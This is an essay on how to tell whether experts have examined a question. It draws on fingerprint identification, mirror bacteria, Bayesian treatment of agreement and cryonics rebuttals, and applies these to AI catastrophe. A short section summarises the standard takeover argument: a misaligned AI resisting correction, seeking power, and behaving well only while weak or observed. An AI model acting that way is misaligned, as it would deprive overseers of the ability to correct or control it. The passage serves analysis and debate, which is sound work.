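# Unconsidered consensus: how to tell whether experts have examined a question, and whether AI researchers had examined AI catastrophe

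## What is an unconsidered consensus?

An unconsidered consensus is an opinion that most specialists in a field share although few of them have studied the question. Every field has some, because nobody can investigate everything that borders on their subject. Specialists fill the gaps as other people do, from general background and from what colleagues tell them. An outsider who asks for their view may be unable to tell whether it is based on years of work or none. This problem has become important in the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, because people on both sides appeal to what AI researchers think.

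Fingerprint identification is a well-documented example. An examiner compares a partial, often smudged print from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person, and judges whether the same finger made both. Examiners long agreed that the method never fails. In 1993 the US Supreme Court listed a technique's error rate among the things judges may weigh before they admit expert testimony. *More than Zero* (Cole, 2005) documents that examiners and government lawyers later claimed in court that the rate for fingerprints was zero, though they had not measured it. As late as 2009, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported that no systematic, controlled study of examiners' accuracy existed. Yet Cole lists 22 publicly reported misidentifications, and examiners had also made mistakes in proficiency tests. None of this changed the consensus much. In 2004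 FBI examiners matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer with no connection to the attack, and one of the men who had confirmed the match still told a reporter that fingerprints were infallible.

The FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation, published the missing test in 2011. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), 169 volunteer examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints, some deliberately difficult, without knowing which pairs matched. They declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different sources, or about 0.1%. Where both prints came from the same source, they wrongly ruled out a match 7.5% of the time. Examiners had therefore been nearly right about false matches but far off about misses. An unexamined opinion can still be roughly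 right, but before 2011 jurors had no good way to tell which parts of this opinion were.

A **considered verdict** is an opinion that a field holds after enough of its members have examined the main arguments and evidence. A **default attitude** is an opinion that specialists give on a question they have not studied, based on general background, habit or colleagues' opinions. It may be sincere and long held, unlike the answers that some survey respondents make up on the spot.

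A default attitude and a considered verdict are ends of a scale, and "enough" examination has no exact value. A field's place on the scale depends on how many members have looked, how thoroughly, and whether they looked at this question or a related one. Fingerprint examiners knew a great deal about ridge patterns. How often a trained person errs with a poor print is a separate question, as much about people as about prints, and examiners had mostly their own confidence to go on when answering it. The field then changed gradually, with no single date on which its default attitude became a considered verdict. An FBI committee recommended controlled tests in 2006, the first large results came five years later, and the same research team went on to publish 15 more papers.

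### Four states that look alike

Individual specialists differ in the same way, and outsiders can't easily see the differences. Mirror life is an example. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" molecules and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) confirms that nobody has made one yet.

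Suppose that in 2020 a journalist had asked four biologists whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous outside a laboratory, and all four had given the same answer, that there was no good evidence of danger. The first had worked through what such a bacterium could eat and how immune systems would respond to it, and had concluded that it would die out. The second had done the same work and considered the question still open. The third had never thought about it before the journalist asked. The fourth was relying on a respected colleague's remark that mirror bacteria would starve.

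In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, published the first thorough analysis of the risks. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) report that most of the group were sceptical at first but became "deeply concerned" that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems and spread through ecosystems. John Glass, one of the group, told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that many of them had assumed the bacteria would not survive outside a laboratory, for lack of mirror-image nutrients. When they checked, they found that nature supplies enough nutrients the bacteria could use. Their assumption had been a default attitude, even though some of them were among the people best placed to test it.

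Their new opinion is better examined, but it is not yet the verdict of a whole field, because people who looked into the question and stayed unworried would probably not have signed. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told the same reporter that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. That is a relevant reason not to worry, but the quotation doesn't show whether he reached this view after working through the group's technical report of almost 300 pages or already held it.

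Of the four biologists, the one who holds the question open and the one who has never asked it are perhaps the easiest to confuse, since neither believes anything either way. The philosopher Jane Friedman has done the most to distinguish them. Some philosophers had treated suspending judgment about a claim as simply believing neither the claim nor its denial. Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* (2013) gives counterexamples. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. The same can be true of claims people understand. Friedman's readers understand the claim that Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, but until she mentioned it, most of them had not believed it, denied it or been agnostic about it.

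On Friedman's account, being agnostic requires an attitude to the question itself. The agnostic about God, for example, has a roughly neutral opinion. Someone can think about a question and form no belief without having such an attitude. Friedman imagines a reader who begins to wonder whether Friedman's mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970. Before he gets far, a plumber arrives to fix the shower, and he drops the subject. He has considered the question and has no belief about it, but he isn't agnostic, because he simply stopped thinking about it. A deliberate refusal to believe is not enough either. Someone who cannot bear to think about spiders may resist every belief about their eyesight without taking any position on how well they see. The counterparts in professional life are the researcher who put a troubling paper aside when a deadline came and the one who finds the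 whole subject distasteful.

Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, goes further and ties suspension to inquiry, arguing that to suspend judgment on a question is to keep it on one's agenda and stay somewhat open to information that bears on it. The philosopher Matthew McGrath objects that people can suspend judgment and also set the inquiry aside, for instance because the present evidence is too messy. Friedman (2024) replies in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* that suspension is like curiosity, which can last a long time without leading anyone to act. Both agree that suspension is an attitude and not just a lack of belief. If Friedman is also right that it involves openness to new information, a field that has suspended judgment on a question should notice new evidence about it, while a field that has never asked the question may overlook that evidence.

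However, suspending judgment does not prove that someone has examined the question. A second reader in the jury example sees at once that he has no evidence, and genuinely suspends judgment within seconds. An expert who says that nobody can know yet may therefore have studied the question for months or thought about it for a moment, and only in the first case is the opinion a considered one.

The biologist who repeats a colleague does hold a belief, and it is as well founded as the colleague's. The biologist is passing on a result if the colleague studied the question, but if the colleague was also repeating someone, it may be that nobody in the chain ever studied it.

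### Deference and the idealised consensus

This matters because most people form most of their beliefs by **deference**: they adopt the experts' opinion instead of judging the arguments themselves. **Epistemic modesty** is the view that people should match their beliefs to the balance of expert opinion, almost regardless of their own impressions. Gregory Lewis (2017) defends a strong version in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that a person's credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) should depend almost entirely on the credences of those at least as well placed to judge. On his view, a person's own conviction counts for no more than that of one other equally competent person.

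The argument starts from a symmetry between two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have the same information. Adam gives a credence of 0.8 that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. An outsider who knows only this should say 0.6, and over thousands of such trees that policy would produce smaller errors than siding with either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows, so they should move to 0.6 too. Adding more judges reduces the error further, because independent errors partly cancel. The expected error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred guesses is about ten times as accurate as one guess. When the others are real experts, splitting the difference gives one's own view too much weight, and it is better to defer to them entirely, as someone with a sundial, in Lewis's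 comparison, should take the time from the atomic clock.

Lewis wants people to follow an "idealised consensus of experts", and a head count of a profession may be a poor guide to it. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming, explosives experts would generally have said no, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Expertise is also uneven within a profession. Public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine. Deference between experts distorts the count too. Suppose Adam's estimate is 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each start at 0.4. Beatrice moves to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, and Charlie then averages all three figures and gets 0.6, although the original judgments average 0.53. Charlie has given Adam's judgment one and a half times the weight it would have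 in an equal average, and readers can't tell this from the published numbers.

A modest person therefore has to know whether the relevant experts have examined the question. When new evidence has not yet reached them, Lewis recommends forecasting what they would think after seeing it and believing that, with a discount for one's own enthusiasm. He describes a bet to test such forecasts, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case and the loser pays the fee. The mirror-life group ran something like this test on themselves, and a forecast that copied their opinions from a few years earlier would have been wrong.

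Discovering that experts hold only a default attitude does not justify ignoring them. Lewis asks anyone who tries, "How are you better?" If most public health specialists have not studied nicotine, a few people in neighbouring fields probably have, and they still know more than an amateur does. The sensible response is to look for them. Lewis concedes that this search draws the follower into the subject, since nobody can decide whether a question belongs to explosives or to physics without learning a little of both. This concession matters because strong modesty was supposed to spare people the arguments, yet they need at least a list of them to check whether the experts have dealt with each. A further problem is how much an unexamined opinion is worth when nothing better can be found.

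### The case for AI catastrophe in five steps

Such a list exists for AI catastrophe, which means AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The standard case for taking it seriously is as follows.

1. **Capability.** People can build AI that is far more capable than they are, in science, strategy, persuasion and the other skills that give humans their power over the world.
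2. **Goals.** Such AI will pursue goals, in the sense that it will plan and choose actions for their effects. It need not be conscious or have feelings.
3. **Misalignment.** The goals may differ from those its makers intended. Developers can reward the behaviour they observe, but more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour in training. The difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend is the **alignment problem**.
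4. **Instrumental convergence.** Very different goals give an agent the same subgoals. Almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation, keeps its aim unchanged and has more resources, so a misaligned AI has reason to resist correction and gain power, without any malice towards people.
5. **Failure to stop it.** People may not notice or prevent this in time, because the system behaves well while it is weak or under observation, or because competition pushes its owners to use it anyway.

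Most of the argument appears in five texts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the steps in a book-length argument and added that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, attributed the danger to giving machines fixed objectives and proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Joseph Carlsmith's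 *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divided the argument into explicit premises and assigned a probability to each.

Carlsmith divides the argument slightly differently, into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it. His original estimates were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%; he later raised the total to more than 10%. A critic needs to refute only one premise, but refuting a claim the argument doesn't use, such as that machines will come to hate people, doesn't weaken it. Small differences between estimates also compound. In the five-step version, someone who gives each step 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends at 33%, and someone who gives each 50% ends at 3%. Two people can consider the whole argument with equal care and still differ by a factor of ten, so a low estimate isn't by itself evidence that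 someone hasn't read the argument.

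## How much is an unexamined expert opinion worth?

An unexamined expert opinion is usually worth something, but much less than the number of experts who share it suggests. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the people who agree are competent to judge the question and have judged it at least partly for themselves, and experts who share a default attitude may meet neither condition.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can choose between them without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use:

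1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other's arguments;
2. how many other experts agree with each;
3. what qualified judges think of each expert, including the credentials they have awarded;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record.

The arguments are often too technical for a novice to check, but a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as an indirect sign of greater expertise, but warns that a well-coached speaker can look better informed than they are. An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Track records may be the best evidence, because a prediction that only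 an expert can make often becomes easy for anyone to check. In 2001 few people could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

When nobody has studied a question, most of this evidence is missing. The experts have no worked-out arguments to compare, and their credentials and track records show how good they are at the questions they do study. The main evidence left is how many of them agree.

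### What agreement adds

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers make the belief no more credible than the guru alone does. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when another person repeats it.

We can put figures on this using odds, where 3 to 1 in favour of a claim means a probability of 75%. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose someone studies a yes-or-no question and has a 70% chance of getting it right, whichever answer is correct. If they say yes, the odds of yes rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3.

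If five people study the question independently and all say yes, their answers multiply the odds by (7/3)^5, or about 69. A listener who began at even odds should then be almost 99% confident. If the five split three to two, the opposing answers cancel and the factor is 7/3, the same as for one person.

Now suppose that ninety-five of their colleagues have never studied the question and all repeat one shared default. The default is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and is worth 1.5 to 1. Hearing it from the first colleague moves the listener from even odds to 60%. The other ninety-four add nothing, because they would have repeated the default whether it was right or wrong. A listener who treated all ninety-five answers as independent would raise 1.5 to the 95th power and reach odds of more than fifty million billion to one. If the five who have studied the question say yes and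 the ninety-five say no, the odds favour yes by about 46 to 1, although a head count favours no by 95 to 5.

Goldman proves the general point that a second believer adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who fails this test is a "non-discriminating reflector", even if they often disagree with the first. For example, a colleague who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time adds no evidence by agreeing if that rate is the same whether the expert is right or wrong.

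Partial independence is enough, and Goldman describes two ways to get it. One is to reach the answer by a separate route, such as a different experiment. The other is to listen to a colleague's reasons, look for objections the colleague missed, and find that the objections fail. So members of a field don't all have to repeat the original work, but some of them have to read it critically.

Outsiders usually can't tell which experts have checked a question independently, so they lose much of the evidence that agreement could give them. Suppose each of the ninety-five colleagues has a one-in-twenty chance of having checked, with 70% reliability, and otherwise repeats the default. On average, about five will have checked. If all ninety-five agree, the possibility that some checked multiplies the odds by only about 7, on top of the default's factor of 1.5. Five agreeing colleagues who were known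 to have checked would multiply the odds by 69 instead. The unanimous agreement is weaker evidence because it may mean either that the checkers all confirmed the default or that hardly anyone checked.

These reliabilities are invented, and in practice five people who have studied a question are never fully independent. If they had the same teacher and read the same book, their five opinions may be worth little more than one. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows nothing about such links can reasonably assume there are none. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same person.

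### What makes a consensus trustworthy

Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), thinks Goldman's test is too strict about influence. Scientists who divide up a problem depend on one another's results, yet a large group working this way does better than isolated individuals. And people who never talk to each other may give the same answer for conflicting reasons. Miller thinks what matters is varied evidence, and that independence between people is only a rough sign of it.

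Miller asks what best explains a consensus. It could be shared knowledge, but it could also be luck, a common bias or a decision to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses when they signed a report on atomic radiation. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation to the extent that a consensus meets three conditions. The first is that the members share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are really agreeing to the same thing. The second is "apparent consilience", meaning that several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.

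The third is social diversity. Miller defends it with a thought experiment in which population studies and chemical analyses all suggest that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. The consensus looks well supported until people learn that tobacco companies paid for all the research. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

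A default attitude fails the second condition almost by definition, because nobody has yet gathered the different kinds of evidence. It may also fail the first, because when two researchers say that AI will not destroy humanity, one may mean "in the next ten years" and the other "ever".

Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, sets a higher standard, because he wants to identify claims that scientists will never have to give up. He requires the relevant scientific community to be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it to be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers argues that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. In a summary for OUPblog, he adds that the consensus must be "born of scientific labour", which excludes default attitudes, however popular. Fingerprint examiners' faith in their method might have met the 95% criterion,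 but it would not have met the requirement of scientific labour.

The criteria are meant to be sufficient for calling something a fact. A claim that fails them may still be true, and most open questions fail them. Vickers's historical record is also hard to check, since nobody polled most scientific communities of the past. Stomach ulcers are a possible counterexample. According to Miller, a consensus that excess acid caused them lasted about thirty years from the mid-1950s, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria were responsible. Miller gives several separate causes for the mistake. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics. To reject the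 counterexample, Vickers would have to say that too few doctors would have called the acid theory a fact, or that the community was not diverse enough. Either answer may be right, but both are judgments made in hindsight.

### Experts who answer outside their field

A default attitude may also come from the wrong experts. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran trials and found that the doses did neither. Pauling then accused the medical establishment of fraud.

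Pauling's case is easy to spot, but Ballantyne's definitions also cover subtler ones. An expert needs enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. A field is a set of questions, which may be much narrower than a university department. By these definitions, the fingerprint examiners were trespassing when they testified about their own error rate, even though the subject was fingerprints.

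Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common with "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. The cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, for example, is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. The case for AI catastrophe is also hybridized. Machine-learning researchers have direct evidence about whether training produces the behaviour that developers want. They have less direct evidence about whether competing companies or governments would switch off a profitable system that had begun to look dangerous, a question that belongs to the fifth step of the argument.

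Ballantyne objects to confident opinions outside one's competence, but not to people who investigate. The philosopher Alfred Mele, for example, learned enough neuroscience to assess claims that it had disproved free will. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith replies that Ballantyne never settles who decides who is trespassing. This is a serious problem, because established experts could use the label to keep critics out. It is fairer to ask whether the speaker has the evidence and skills a question requires than which department they belong to, though people will still disagree about what the question requires.

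Mattias Skipper (2020) argues in *The Humility Heuristic* that an adviser's assertion usually deserves more trust if the same adviser has admitted ignorance about something else, because someone who will say "I don't know" is less likely to assert things that are false. Skipper presents this as a rule of thumb with exceptions and doesn't claim that the effect is large. A researcher who answers one question and says of the next "I've never looked into that" has told the listener that they haven't examined the second question, and has also given some reason to trust their answer to the first.

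### When a quick dismissal is reliable

There is a strong case for trusting some opinions that experts form in seconds. A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine that is supposed to give out more energy than it takes in without looking at the drawings. Conservation of energy has survived more than 150 years of tests in very different systems, and it rules out the machine however it is built. The physicist doesn't need to know where the inventor went wrong.

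In one sense this dismissal is not evidence, since the physicist would have rejected the machine even if it worked. The evidence comes from the tests of the law, and the listener learns from the physicist that the law applies here. So it does no harm if a hundred physicists all repeat the same textbook, because the experiments behind it were independent even if the physicists are not.

Gregory Lewis gives a mathematical example in a 2018 discussion with Oliver Habryka, who designs online discussion platforms. They say someone approached a friend of Lewis's with a notebook that supposedly disproved the continuum hypothesis, a famous claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians have proved that no one can disprove it from the standard axioms of set theory unless those axioms contradict each other. Lewis would therefore be almost certain, before opening the notebook, that it contained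 a mistake.

Researchers also judge a claim when they decide not to study it. Their time is limited, so if thousands of them pass over a claim that would make whoever proved it famous, many have probably glanced at it and seen little promise. Lewis notes in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that experts sometimes know an argument but don't discuss it because they think it very weak, so a lack of published discussion doesn't prove that nobody has thought about it.

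However, a claim can be unpromising to research and still be true. Researchers also avoid questions that no available experiment could settle, that nobody will fund, or that fall between two departments. Fingerprint examiners neglected a question that was important and easy to test. A decision not to study a claim is good evidence against it only when the people who made the decision would have noticed if the claim were true and gained from pursuing it.

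Quick dismissals deserve the most trust when the question falls under principles that the field has tested. A true principle on a related subject isn't enough, because experts can make a mistake in applying it to the case. Lewis mentions astronomers who thought space travel infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration required, but they were not experts on whether anyone could produce it. The doctors who ruled out stomach bacteria were right that the stomach is acidic, but they wrongly assumed that bacteria couldn't live there. The biologists who expected mirror bacteria to starve were right that bacteria need food they can use, but wrong to infer that mirror bacteria would have none.

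People can also dismiss a subject too easily by distrusting everyone who studies it. Ballantyne admits that astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but rejects their claims because he considers their methods unreliable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that this persuades only people who already agree, and that a critic could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. The objection is weaker against someone who can point to tests that astrology has failed. A specialist who dismisses a claim should be able to say which principle rules it out and how the field has tested that principle in similar cases. A specialist who dismisses AI catastrophe should therefore name a tested principle that rules out one of the five steps, rather than just say that it sounds like science fiction.

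### The charge that the experts have not looked

Cranks often say that the experts have not looked, and Lewis presses this objection hard. He writes that most crackpots have a story of persecution to explain why the mainstream rejects them, and that some of the harshest critics of medicine are people promoting alternatives to it. Even the most reputable contrarians seem to him to be wrong more often than right, though they do better than chance. He is most suspicious of explanations so sweeping that they leave the outsider with no equals.

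If nearly all cranks say that the experts haven't examined the question, and so do nearly all the outsiders who later prove right, then hearing this claim doesn't help a listener tell them apart. But it is a factual claim about what the experts have read, tested and written, and it can be true even when a crank makes it. It was true of the fingerprint examiners, and anyone could have confirmed it by asking to see their measurements.

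Lewis and Habryka disagree about how often an outsider should act on such a discovery. Lewis thinks most people, including most of the clever people in his audience, would do better to defer more. Habryka accepts that expert opinion is important evidence but thinks a rule of deference hides the hard part, which is deciding whom to count as an expert. For example, theologians believe in God, philosophers mostly do not, and philosophers of religion mostly do. Lewis concedes that anyone can "gerrymander" the experts to get the answer they want.

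Lewis and Habryka disagree most sharply about a person who spends a couple of hours searching online before the 2003 invasion of Iraq and concludes that Iraq has no chemical weapons. Lewis would give this conclusion practically no weight, because thousands of people have opinions on the subject and some have spent years studying it. Habryka would give it a probability of 20% or 30% at most, but that is still enormously more than he would give the notebook on the continuum hypothesis. He judges experts by whether their framework is one "that we've seen work". Mathematics passes this test easily, but he knew of no large class of experts who reliably got questions like the one about Iraq right. He would also learn a good deal from a friend who explained their reasoning, because the experts he had heard gave only their conclusions. Lewis answers that a professor of Middle Eastern security would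 also explain their reasoning if asked, and that people overrate their friends' judgment unless they test it.

No such stockpiles turned up after the invasion, but one case can't decide between two policies. Habryka's question about frameworks is the better guide to how much an unexamined opinion is worth, because it separates a physicist assessing a perpetual motion machine from an expert who has only an impression. Lewis is more convincing about what to do next. When experts have no tested framework, an outsider often has none either, and a general talent for reasoning needs a track record before anyone else should rely on it. Their cold fusion example shows how easily the two kinds of opinion can be confused. Habryka says he would be torn between an average physicist and a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) who had spent a week on the question. Lewis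 grants that physicists don't usually work on cold fusion and may just find it weird, but his 2017 essay put its probability at about 1 in 100,000, citing a strong consensus across the sciences. That consensus is worth a lot if it is based on laboratories' failed attempts to reproduce the effect, but much less if it is based on physicists finding the idea weird.

Anyone who accuses experts of not examining a question should, in fairness, say which experts and which question they mean, and decide what counts as examining it before checking who did. Otherwise they may be tempted to raise the standard each time an expert meets it. They might object that a physicist who has read one book on the subject hasn't read the right one, and then, once the physicist has read that, object that he read it without an open mind. They should also accept a brief dismissal as informed if it cites a tested principle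 that applies to the case.

Proving the charge doesn't prove the outsider's claim. In the example with ninety-five colleagues, it lowers the odds from an absurdly high figure to 1.5 to 1, which still favours the colleagues' answer. The outsider needs separate evidence to lower the odds further.

The accuser must also look for these signs among people on their own side. Lewis complained in 2017 that effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities in which concern about AI is common, deferred to a small set of "thought leaders" while urging everyone else to think independently. If he was right, many of the people in those communities who fear AI catastrophe were repeating a few others, and their numbers should be discounted in the same way as the ninety-five colleagues.

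## What do published rebuttals show?

To find out whether a field has examined a claim, a reader can start with the rebuttals its members have published. A good rebuttal is evidence that at least one specialist has studied the argument, because it is hard to write one otherwise. A poor one may show only that the writer dislikes the conclusion. The five questions below form an **engagement checklist** that helps to distinguish good rebuttals from poor ones.

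1. **Does the critic state the argument in a form its defenders accept?** They don't have to like the wording, but they should recognise the argument as theirs. A critic who gets it wrong has probably relied on a summary or on the argument's reputation.
2. **Does the critic name the premise they deny?** "That's fantasy" rejects only the conclusion, and readers can't tell what evidence would change the critic's mind. In the case of AI catastrophe, a critic should say which of the five steps fails.
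3. **Does the critic give a reason?** It may be an experiment, a calculation or a tested principle, and it can be short. A physicist who cites conservation of energy against a perpetual motion machine needs only one sentence.
4. **Does the critic answer the best known reply?** Defenders of an old argument have usually heard the obvious objections. If a critic repeats one without mentioning the standard answer, readers can't tell whether the critic has met that answer.
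5. **Do others in the field take up the exchange?** One careful critic doesn't give a field a considered verdict. Colleagues also have to test the rebuttal and the replies to it.

The five-question checklist measures only how far a critic has engaged with an argument, not whether the critic is right.

### The case for cryonics and its official dismissal

Cryonics is the storage of dead people's bodies, or just their brains, at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Its defenders agree that nobody can do this now. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics*, Merkle (1992) accepts that freezing causes damage that current medicine cannot repair, and asks whether known physics and chemistry would allow a later technology to repair it. On this view, a person is permanently dead only when the brain is so disrupted that its original structure could not be inferred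 with any technology, which defenders call information-theoretic death.

The argument therefore needs three main premises: lasting physical structures in the brain hold memory and personality, preservation keeps enough of those structures, and someone will eventually be able to use them. Defenders describe two ways to use them, repairing the brain with molecular machines and whole brain emulation, which means scanning the brain and simulating it on a computer.

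The specialists closest to the subject are cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures. In 1982 their professional body, the Society for Cryobiology, adopted a by-law allowing it to expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead for later revival. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (Crowley, 2010) reprints the by-law, the accompanying policy statement and several drafts. One draft put the chance of revival at zero and another called it "infinitesimally low". In a third, the society's board declined to discuss how remote the possibility was. The final statement was milder, after a cryonics supporter threatened to sue over the drafts' references to fraud. It called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science" and said that the knowledge needed for revival did not exist.

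Voting members approved the statement by 93% to 7%, but only 46% of about 395 members voted, so roughly 170 people voted for it. The statement also does badly on the checklist because it names no premise that defenders hold; they already agreed that the knowledge did not exist. Some drafts mentioned freezing injury as a reason, but only in general terms.

### Crowley's search

The blogger Paul Crowley was considering paying £25 a month for insurance to fund his cryonic preservation, and he wanted to read the case against it first. In *A survey of anti-cryonics writing*, Crowley (2010) describes searching the web, PubMed and Google Scholar, asking for help on several online forums, and writing to critics and other experts. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, recommended three authors, but two advocated cryonics and the third thought it technically feasible. The neuroscientist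 Peter Dayan sent literature on memory but knew of no technical critique. The most detailed article Crowley found cited sources without listing them, and its author later explained that it was a high school assignment.

Crowley concluded that there was apparently no rebuttal of what advocates actually say by anyone who had studied the claims in detail and still considered them pseudoscience. When he pressed the cryobiologist John Bischof for more, Bischof replied that what mattered was whether tissue was alive or dead when it was frozen, and that he could not make this clearer in writing.

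This was one outsider's search, and it had gaps. Crowley had no email addresses for Arthur Rowe and Peter Mazur, two leading cryobiologists who opposed cryonics. Crowley (2010) acknowledges in *More on anti-cryonics writing* that he also missed an exchange between Merkle and the cryobiologist David Pegg that a cryonics magazine had printed in 1993. He has since signed up for cryonics.

The most informed criticism then appeared in the comments under that follow-up post. A sceptical blogger who signed as CP argued that the main evidence for preserving whole organs came from small, badly controlled experiments on rabbit kidneys. CP also criticised a well-known report on whole brain emulation because everything its proposed scans would miss also happened to be judged unnecessary. A researcher at 21st Century Medicine, the company behind the kidney experiments, replied that the team had tested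 eight kidneys at −45°C with consistent results. But the researcher conceded that only one kidney cooled to about −130°C had gone on to support a rabbit for long, that the kidney results said almost nothing about human brains, and that supporters of cryonics tend to underestimate how hard repair would be. CP conceded that revival was not impossible, given enough time and progress.

By then they were arguing mostly about difficulty and the quality of the evidence, and CP had done fairly well on the first four questions. The exchange falls short on the fifth because few specialists joined in. Someone looking for journal articles would not have found this exchange, so a search can easily miss real engagement.

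### Rebuttals that miss the argument

A published rebuttal can also make a field look better informed than it is. Shermer (2001), in *Nano Nonsense and Cryonics*, argued in Scientific American that freezing would ruin a brain as it ruins strawberries, which thaw to mush because ice bursts their cells. Ben Best, then president of the Cryonics Institute, answered that ice forms mainly outside the cells, and that cryonics organisations use antifreeze chemicals to vitrify tissue, which makes it set like glass with very little ice. The strawberry argument therefore fails the first question.

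Quackwatch, a website about health fraud, quoted the strawberry passage as evidence against cryonics. Crowley writes in *Martinenaite and Tavenier on cryonics* that Shermer accepted that the passage did not describe current practice, and that when he pointed this out to Quackwatch's founder, the founder told him to stop pestering him. Readers who found both pages might have counted two rebuttals, though the second only repeated the first, as the followers in Goldman's example repeat their guru. Shermer raised a better objection in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?*, a later Scientific American column. He doubted that a map of the brain's connections is like a program that a computer can run, and pointed out that there are about 100 trillion connections to preserve.

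A long critique can also miss the point in dispute. In December 2010 two students at Roskilde University in Denmark, Evelina Martinenaite and Juliette Tavenier, completed a 57-page report on cryonics. They concluded that current technology cannot preserve a whole human body without severe damage. Crowley called it by far the most serious critique yet, but noted that advocates already agreed with this conclusion. The students did not argue that the damage destroys the information in the brain.

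Two later critics, both neuroscientists, came closer. In 2015 Michael Hendricks identified a premise and gave a reason for rejecting it. He argued in MIT Technology Review that a map of the brain's connections, or connectome, is not enough to simulate it. He studies a worm with 302 neurons, and scientists have known all their connections for decades but still can't simulate the worm. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth replied point by point in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He said that the missing knowledge concerns how each type of neuron behaves, and that researchers can get it from other experiments. Hendricks answered that they did not disagree about most things, and that his main target was companies that sell a service based on technology that doesn't exist. Some of their dispute was about the word "connectome", which another commenter, Robert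 McIntyre, thought they were using differently. Hendricks seemed to mean a wiring diagram, while Hayworth meant everything that a scientist could infer from detailed microscope images.

Clive Coen of King's College London gave more biological detail in *To store perchance to thaw* (2016). He argues that the tight lining of the brain's blood vessels and the fatty sheaths around nerve fibres slow the protective chemicals, so some tissue may freeze before they reach it. Neurons essential to memory are also among the first to suffer when oxygen runs out. These are reasons to doubt the second premise. But Coen mostly discusses whether a thawed brain could work again. He gives repair by nanotechnology only a few sentences and doesn't discuss scanning. Hendricks had focused on simulation instead. Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* complains that he treated this as the whole of cryonics,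 when some supporters expect doctors to repair the original brain.

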